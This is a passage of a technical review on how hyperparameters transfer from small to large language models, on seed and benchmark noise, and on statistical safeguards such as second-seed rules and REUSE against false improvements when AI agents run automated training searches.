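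Weight decay causes a more basic problem. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how much weight updates changed each layer's output during the training of Llama-style language models. μP assumes that updates line up with the inputs much better than the weights do, but this held only briefly at the start of training. After that, an update of a given size relative to the weights had about the same effect at every width, so it needed no correction for width.

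With standard weight decay, μP still applies its correction late in training, when updates in a model 16 times as wide are a quarter as large relative to the weights. With independent weight decay, the developer raises the decay coefficient by the same factor that μP divides the learning rate by. This eventually cancels the correction, and learning rates transferred well with this method in models with up to a billion parameters. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mostly acts as a slow start to training. They could largely replace it with a longer warmup, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises.

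Lingle's results only partly fit this. Standard weight decay prevented transfer from the smallest model. But with one fixed value of independent weight decay, the best learning rate didn't transfer either, possibly because the larger models trained unstably. The best combination of learning rate and decay appeared to transfer, so it may be better to tune the two together.

### Fitting a law instead

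A developer can also measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a curve through the results. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They trained models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters at seven learning rates, on about 120 billion tokens each. At each size, they fitted a parabola to the loss as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate and took its lowest point. The best rate for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens followed

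$$\eta^* = 38.46\, N^{-0.2219}\, D^{-0.3509}$$

Doubling the model size lowers the best rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. Going from 3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens to 12 billion and 500 billion cuts it to 45% of its former value. (If $N$ and $D$ are plain counts, the formula gives about 0.00004 for the smaller of these two runs, half the lowest rate in the grid, so anyone who copies it should check the units first.)

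Zhou and colleagues then trained target models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either this law or an extended version of μTransfer. Models tuned with the law scored higher at both sizes on two sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Only one model was trained per method at each size, so seed noise could explain the difference, though the advantage persisted through training at 12 billion parameters. Tuning separate learning rates for different parts of the network brought no significant gain, which is evidence that μP's layer-by-layer rates aren't needed in this setting.

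A fitted law applies to the conditions of its experiments. Zhou and colleagues' law describes the phase of training with a constant learning rate, while most earlier laws assumed a rate that falls along a cosine curve. They also kept the batch size at 4 million tokens, so their law can't be used to choose it. Developers often choose batch size with a separate rule. OpenAI based GPT-3's on the gradient noise scale, a measure of how much gradients differ between training examples.

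### How an error at small scale grows

Near the optimum, as Lourie and colleagues found, the loss is roughly a parabola plus constant seed noise. Suppose that doubling or halving the best learning rate raises the loss by $C = 0.01$, close to the curvature in Lingle's table at width 512. A researcher tries three rates, each four times the last, which puts them $h = 2$ doublings apart, and fits a parabola. If the middle rate is close to the best one and the seed noise is $\sigma = 0.01$, the standard error of the estimated optimum is about

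$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{4Ch} \approx 0.18 \text{ doublings}$$

The estimate is therefore typically off by a factor of $2^{0.18} \approx 1.13$, which hardly matters at that size. Now suppose the researcher does this for models with 0.55, 1, 2 and 3 billion parameters and draws a straight line through the logarithms of the best rates. With $x$ for the logarithm of model size and $x_0$ for the target's, the error of the prediction is larger than the error at each small size by a factor of

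$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}}$$

| Target size (parameters) | Growth of the error | Typical error in the learning rate | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 1.8 times | factor of 1.24 | 0.001 |
| 100 billion | 3.4 times | factor of 1.5 | 0.004 |
| 1 trillion | 5.1 times | factor of 1.9 | 0.008 |

A single bad measurement can cause a larger error. If the estimate for the smallest model is twice the true value, the line becomes too steep, and the predicted rate for 100 billion parameters is about four times too low. More seeds would reduce the random error, but not the error from a relationship that bends beyond the tested sizes. The last column also assumes that the loss rises equally on both sides of the optimum, but for Lingle's widest model, a rate that is too high can be far worse than one that is too low.

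μTransfer takes the slope from theory, so the proxy's error of 0.18 doublings would carry over to the full-size model without growing. But if the theoretical slope is wrong, running more seeds won't correct it.

### Seed noise in pretraining

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order and grouping of the training text. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent between seeds. The exceptions were two of the ten 410-million-parameter models, whose training loss spiked and whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average.

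Two bad runs out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%. For a developer with only one run, the chance of such a failure may matter more than the ordinary variation between runs. Models with similar accuracy also gave different answers. Agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice questions settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

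In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes that differed in their sources and in how strictly they were filtered. They used three seeds for each combination of size and recipe. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes on most tests. Each estimate comes from only three runs, so the highest ones may overstate the true variation. If the true standard deviation were 1.05 points for all 25 recipes, the largest of the 25 estimates would typically still be about 2.

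### Choosing a data recipe with small models

Developers also use small models as proxies to choose training data. Magnusson and colleagues tested how often the better of two data recipes at a small size was also better at 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe about 80% of the time, so roughly 60 of the 300 possible pairs were ranked in the wrong order. Eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did no better for the same compute.

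Part of the error is seed noise. If two recipes differ by 1 point at the small size and the seed noise is also 1 point, comparing single runs picks the worse recipe 24% of the time, and comparing averages of three runs picks it 11% of the time. More seeds don't help when one recipe is better for small models and the other for large ones.

The proxy's learning rate can also change which data recipe wins. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web dataset and on a version with more of its duplicates removed. Raising the learning rate slightly from one ordinary value changed the winner from the original dataset to the other version. As with optimizers, comparing both recipes at the same settings is unfair because the developers will tune the final model for whichever recipe they choose.

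Wang and colleagues suggest training the proxies with a very low learning rate. In a small step, the change in loss depends mostly on how well the gradient on the training data aligns with the gradient on the validation data. In larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters, and it can reverse the ranking of two data recipes. Across 23 recipes, lowering the proxies' learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00001 raised their rank correlation with tuned 1-billion-parameter models to above 0.95. Proxies trained this way are poor models, but that doesn't matter if they are used only to rank the data. The method is promising but isn't guaranteed to work for much larger models, because the proof covers only a simplified type of network and the largest target models had 1 billion parameters.

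### Averaging checkpoints and choosing less noisy benchmarks

A benchmark score also varies between checkpoints of the same run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more variation between the last checkpoints also had more variation between seeds ($R^2$ of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). Someone with a single run can therefore compare its last checkpoints to get a rough idea of which benchmarks are noisy.

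A benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the differences between benchmarks in how often small models picked the right recipe. This ratio is the spread of scores between different models divided by the variation between the last checkpoints. Noise alone didn't predict whether small models would rank recipes correctly.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints, at both the small and the large size, raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of 30 benchmarks. On most individual benchmarks the share changed by less than a point, and on several it fell slightly. On MMLU, an exam benchmark, keeping only the 16 subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratios raised the share by 2.6 points.

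Changing the measure had a much larger effect. Instead of counting correct answers, Heineman and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, expressed in bits per byte of text. These are results for 150-million-parameter models as predictors of 1-billion-parameter ones:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Pairs in the right order, usual score | Pairs, bits per byte |
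|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

Small models can rarely solve the mathematics problems, so their accuracy is mostly noise, but the probability they assign to the correct answer still improves gradually. However, a smooth measure like this in a small model may predict the same measure in a large model without predicting the large model's accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues tested this with a similar measure. On programming tasks, it predicted the larger models' accuracy about 80% of the time. On two mathematics benchmarks, it barely beat chance unless they also used the smooth measure to judge the larger models.

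### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers often train language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers often test the resulting models on very small benchmarks. AIME'24, from a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points.

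Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine finished models 20 times each with different sampling seeds, which determine the random choices a model makes while writing an answer. The standard deviation of the scores was between 5 and 15 points, and was largest on small benchmarks. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

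They then retested published models under one set of conditions. All the models below except the first had gone through reinforcement learning, starting from R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The AIME scores are averages over ten sampling seeds:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
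| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement from the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points on both the 2024 and 2025 problems. STILL-3 gained 6 points on the 2024 problems and less than 2 on the 2025 ones, which suggests that some of its gain was specific to the older test. The result for FastCuRL is less clear, because Hochlehnert and colleagues judge that its gain did not carry over significantly to the 2025 problems, but its 4.7-point gain on them is about 2.3 standard errors, given the spread between sampling seeds.

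Other gains were real but looked smaller next to a stronger baseline. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4% on the benchmark MATH500, depending on the method, but the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. Similarly, the advantage of other pretraining optimizers over AdamW shrank once researchers tuned AdamW properly. Gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions from stronger models held up better. One model trained this way, OpenThinker, scored 30.5% on AIME'24 and 26.0% on AIME'25, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting point.

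These experiments repeated only the test, so they show that DeepScaleR is better than R1-Distill but not that its training method would work as well with another seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* repeated the training as well, fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model for reasoning in Greek with three seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training recipe, although three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation from 2.3 to 28 points. The weakest model failed to write its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others, so much of the difference may be in formatting rather than reasoning.

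Repeated testing is enough when the claim is only about particular models. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) compared fixed with varied prompts for two models that write computer-checked proofs. With each of three sampling seeds, varied prompts helped the model trained with reinforcement learning and hurt the fine-tuned one. If varying the prompts made no difference, all six results would fit this pattern about once in 64 tries.

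### What to report from a single run

A developer who can't repeat the full-size run can still report a good deal:

- **The search on small models.** This includes the proxy sizes, the ranges and number of trials, the number of seeds, and the rule for scaling the settings up. If the best value was at the edge of a range, readers should know.
- **A prediction made in advance.** The developer can predict the large model's loss from the small ones before training it, then publish both numbers. A large miss suggests that something changed with scale, though a close match doesn't prove that the settings were the best possible.
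- **Variation between the last checkpoints.** This gives a rough guide to which benchmark differences are too small to interpret. It can't show whether the whole run was unlucky, so the developer should also report loss spikes and restarts.
- **Repeated tests of the finished model.** Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten sampling seeds on small benchmarks, with the mean and standard deviation, and the exact prompts, software and sampling settings.
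- **Seed noise at the largest size the developer can afford to repeat.** Even three runs of a smaller model can reveal serious instability, but the noise may be different at full size.

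## Letting AI agents run the search

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI agent improves a language model's training program without supervision. A person writes instructions in plain text, and the agent repeats a short loop:

1. Edit the training program, a single file of about 630 lines.
2. Train a small model for five minutes on one GPU.
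3. Measure the loss on validation text, in bits per byte.
4. Keep the edit if the loss is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.

In the announcement, which Garry's List reposted, Karpathy says that the edits that are kept accumulate in the program as the agent works. Each experiment takes five minutes, so about 100 fit into a night.

Fortune (2026) reports that some critics saw little difference between this approach and AutoML, an older family of programs that choose data, network designs and hyperparameters by running experiments in a loop. Those programs mostly rely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, Karpathy named three differences from hyperparameter tuning: the agent can change any code, it can use each result to choose the next experiment instead of running a sweep,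 and it needs no human intervention.

Bayesian optimization already uses each result to choose the next experiment. An agent differs more in being free to change any code, which removes the fixed search space. Without that space, researchers can't report the ranges searched or draw a tuning curve. The prompt and the choice of language model also become search settings. In practice the difference may be smaller, since Karpathy agreed that many of the agent's edits were ordinary hyperparameter changes.

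The total gains were far too large to be noise. According to *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, one session lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9773. Improvements found on small models also carried over to larger ones and cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

Individual edits are harder to trust. A reader in the Hacker News thread pointed out that the last "kept improvement" in the project's progress chart changed only the random seed, from 42 to 137. Karpathy later noted that seed 137 did not help in another session. The next edit would probably undo any advantage of the new seed, since even tiny changes to training affect the result much as changing the seed does.

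### How a lucky baseline affects later edits

Suppose an edit has no effect on the true average score, and the agent trains both the baseline and the edited program once. With normal seed noise $\sigma$ in each score, the chance that the useless edit wins by more than two noise units is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) = 1 - \Phi(1.41) \approx 0.08$$

Out of 100 useless edits, each tested against a newly trained baseline, about eight would appear to be clear improvements.

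The autoresearch loop doesn't retrain the baseline, though. It compares each edit's score with the best score so far, which includes any luck that helped produce it. If all the edits are useless, the $k$-th one is kept only if it has the best of $k+1$ equally distributed scores, which has probability $1/(k+1)$. Over 100 edits, the loop keeps about 4.2 on average, and the best score ends up about 2.5 noise units above the true average even though the program hasn't improved. This is selection inflation again, but here every later edit must also beat the inflated score.

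When the baseline's score is lucky, the search rejects more useless edits but also more real improvements. An edit with a true gain of one noise unit beats a typical baseline score 84% of the time. If the baseline's score is too high by 2.5 units, the same edit succeeds only 7% of the time. An agent can therefore seem to have run out of ideas when its good edits are being rejected because of one lucky baseline run.

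An unlucky baseline has the opposite effect. Almost any edit beats it, including slightly harmful ones, and the agent then builds on them.

### A second seed for small gains

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, call this build-up of false improvements "champion pollution". In their system, a team of agents works in parallel on one shared program, the champion, so a false improvement affects everyone's later experiments. An agent that has tested an edit follows these rules:

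1. If the edit beats the champion by more than two noise units, it becomes the new champion.
2. If it wins by less than that, train it again with a second seed, and accept it only if both runs beat the champion.
3. If it doesn't win, discard it.

The second run catches many lucky results, but the rule is more lenient than it looks because both runs are compared with the same champion score. If the edit is useless and the champion was trained once, I calculate under the normal model that the edit is accepted about 34% of the time, compared with 50% if the agent keeps whatever scores higher. Most of those false acceptances happen at the second step, when the champion's score was low by chance and is easy to beat twice.

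The chances depend heavily on how lucky the champion's score was:

| Champion's score relative to its true average | Useless edit, keep if higher | Useless edit, second-seed rule | Real gain of one noise unit, keep if higher | Same real gain, second-seed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noise unit too low | 84% | 73% | 98% | 97% |
| Accurate | 50% | 26% | 84% | 73% |
| One noise unit too high | 16% | 3% | 50% | 26% |
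| Two noise units too high | 2% | 0.1% | 16% | 3% |

Retraining the champion with several new seeds would bring its score closer to its true average, but running the edited program more times would not.

The rule also needs an estimate of the noise, which AutoScientists gets from the pairs of runs that the second step produces, starting with three pairs and fixing the estimate after five. This takes no extra training, but with five pairs the true noise could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

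Gao and colleagues tested their system on the autoresearch task. They reran five configurations with new seeds and found a seed noise of about 0.0007 bits per byte. Starting from a champion with a loss of 0.9777, their agents accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730. The total gain was almost seven times the seed noise, more than luck alone would normally produce, but the average gain per accepted change was only about equal to the noise. One of the seven changes only recalibrated the starting champion's score.

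A single autoresearch agent that started from the same champion ran 100 experiments without improving on the champion's loss of 0.9777. Its best loss was 0.9783. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the agent repeatedly making small changes to settings that were already close to their best values. A lucky starting score may also have contributed. If 0.9777 had been typical for that champion, five harmless edits would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one lower loss.

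When both systems started from the original program, AutoScientists reached 0.9777 after 50 experiments and autoresearch reached 0.9790. The gap of 0.0013 is slightly less than two noise units, and each system ran only once, so the result is weak evidence of which would usually win. The evidence is better on a protein task, where the researchers repeated the whole search three times with each system. AutoScientists averaged a correlation of 0.838 and autoresearch 0.809, with spreads of 0.004 and 0.006 respectively.

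Other projects have also started to guard against lucky seeds. Prime Intellect describes a contest to train a model in as few steps as possible. Results must clear a statistical noise threshold to prevent "seed hacking".

### Retraining the finalists

Another approach is to let the agent search with single runs and check its best results afterwards. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, did this for small networks that steer a spacecraft. Their agent could change only a fixed list of hyperparameters, so its search was much closer to ordinary tuning than Karpathy's. The check has four steps:

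1. Train the baseline configuration with ten seeds to measure its average and noise.
2. After the search, retrain the top few configurations with new seeds.
3. Accept a configuration only if its new average beats the baseline's by at least two noise units, and it meets any safety requirement on every seed.
4. Undo the agent's edits one at a time to find out which ones matter.

In the first task, a spacecraft had to reach a target and was scored on its average final distance from it. The baseline averaged 4.04 metres, with a seed noise of 0.26. The agent's best single run reached 0.094 metres with a network 640 units wide. After retraining, the researchers chose a network with 512 units because its results were more reproducible. It averaged 0.101 metres over ten seeds.

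Retraining also changed which configuration was chosen in the second task, where the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The best single run scored 0.33, where lower is better, but its configuration averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and stayed out of the zone on every seed.

These differences from the baseline are so large that they would have passed almost any test. The two-unit rule is less useful for choosing among the finalists, because it is based on noise measured at the baseline. In the first task, the baseline's noise was about 37 times that of the chosen network.

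In the last step, undoing any one of four edits made no clear difference, but undoing all four raised the average distance from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. That increase would be negligible compared with the baseline's noise, but it is large compared with the chosen network's own noise of 0.007, and the researchers kept all four edits.

They also ran only one agent search per task. Retraining with the winning configuration shows that it is good, but not that another search by the same agent would find a similar one.

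### A gain that survived new seeds but not new data

In *Auto-FL-Research*, Roth, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked their results with new seeds and held-out data. They had a coding agent develop methods for federated learning, in which hospitals or devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The agent tried up to 100 candidates on each of 11 tasks, and the researchers then retrained the winner and the baseline with five seeds.

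Nine of the 11 gains held up. On a breast cancer task, the best score during the search was 0.843, but the winner averaged 0.808 when retrained, compared with 0.807 for the baseline. On a celebrity photo task, the winner averaged 0.924 and the baseline 0.925.

Retraining also changed the explanation for one of the gains that held up. On a task with microscope slides of tissue, the agent had chosen a new network design based on published research, and this design averaged 0.749. A control that kept the original design and changed only the training settings averaged 0.794, so the gain probably didn't come from the new design. Another control scored 0.834 in its first run but averaged only 0.738 over five seeds.

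For two tasks, the researchers also split the evaluation data, selecting a candidate on one part and comparing it with the baseline on the other. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, the selected candidate kept a gain of 3 percentage points. On the heart disease task, the gain on the validation part was a false positive.

In the main experiment, the winner on the heart disease data beat the baseline by 7.4 points over five seeds, with an uncertainty of only about 0.3 points. But those runs used the same evaluation data that had guided the search. The held-out check shows that agreement between seeds is poor evidence that a gain will carry over to new patients. It doesn't prove that the 7.4-point gain was false, because it involved a separate selection on less data.

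### REUSE: limiting what the agent learns from the benchmark

An agent that sees every validation score can overtune like any other search, and it can also write new code in response to each score.

An ordinary correction for multiple tests doesn't fully solve the problem, because it assumes that the candidates don't depend on the test data. An agent's later candidates depend on earlier results from the same data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called REUSE to deal with this. After each round, the agent is told which candidate replaced the current system, if any, but is not shown any scores.

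This makes it possible to count the comparisons the agent could make. Once the agent's random draws are fixed, its next candidates depend only on the earlier decisions. One could therefore list in advance every comparison that any sequence of decisions might lead to, and correct for the number of comparisons listed.

Suppose the agent proposes $K$ candidates per round and $p$ of them have replaced the current system before round $t$. Those replacements can have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ ways. For an overall error rate of $\alpha$, REUSE gives each comparison in round $t$ an error budget of

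$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

The first factors in the denominator divide the budget across rounds and across the number of earlier replacements. The binomial term and the powers of $K$ account for the possible histories and the choice among the current candidates. If the agent learns nothing else about the evaluation set, the probability that every accepted change is a real improvement is at least $1-\alpha$.

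The test is an exact, one-sided McNemar test. If the candidate is right on $n_+$ of the $M$ examples that only one system gets right, the p-value is the chance of at least $n_+$ heads in $M$ fair coin tosses. Part of the budget goes to this test and the rest to a lower limit on the size of the improvement.

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates per round, the budget falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to about $4 \times 10^{-16}$ by round 100, after three replacements. If two systems disagree on 6% of a 2,000-example evaluation set, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect grows from about 2.1 to 4.7 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, it grows from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

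### False promotions over 30 seeds

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other acceptance rules on a dataset of forest types. A small language model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, each affecting up to two parts of a classifier, such as its features or hyperparameters. They ran this search with 30 seeds at each of two evaluation-set sizes. They called a change that replaced the current system a promotion, and counted it as false if it did not improve performance on 50,000 separate examples.

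The simplest rule promotes the candidate with the largest gain in each round. Four others imitate the search methods of existing self-improving systems. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides that 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. Improvements are in percentage points, and false promotions are totals over 30 runs:

| Rule | Improvement, 2,000 examples | Promotions per run | False promotions | Improvement, 10,000 examples | Promotions per run | False promotions |
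|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 12.5 | 62 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 13.7 | 59 |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 6.37 | 12.4 | 44 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

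With 2,000 examples, about one in five promotions under the largest-gain rule was false, yet the final system was as good as the one from REUSE, because enough of the other promotions were real to make up for the false ones. Someone who only wants a better classifier therefore has little reason to prefer REUSE here, whose results also varied more between runs. The case for REUSE is much stronger when the goal is to publish a list of changes that work.

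The Bonferroni-style rule also made no false promotions, but it gained only 2.35 points with 2,000 examples, compared with 6.90 points with 10,000. Its strictness therefore reduced the gain mainly when data were scarce.

The reason REUSE did so much better than the Bonferroni-style rule on the smaller set is less clear. With eight candidates per round and half of each budget used for the test, REUSE has the looser threshold only until its first promotion or the end of round six, whichever comes first. After that it is stricter. The theory also allows the agent to choose one candidate using separate development data before each test, which would loosen the early thresholds considerably. REUSE's advantage may therefore depend on how candidates are selected for testing as well as on the threshold formula. The experiment covers a single dataset, so the exact ranking of the rules may not hold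 on others.

REUSE also doesn't address seed noise in training. It tests whether one trained system is better than another, so a change that only swaps the seed can pass if the resulting model really is better. That is fine for deploying that particular model, but it doesn't show that the edit will help when the model is retrained. The guarantee wouldn't apply to the original autoresearch loop either, because that agent sees every validation score.

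Even a real improvement on one benchmark may not help on another. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise the prompts, tools and control code around a fixed language model. They first measured how much the unchanged system's score varied, then rejected candidates that fell below the best score by more than that amount. They also screened out edits that contained task names or answers from the benchmark. The revised system gained 6.0 points on the programming benchmark that guided the search and 1.8 on another that the search had never used. On office tasks, several earlier methods without these restrictions improved on the benchmark used for their search but scored below the starting system on new benchmarks.
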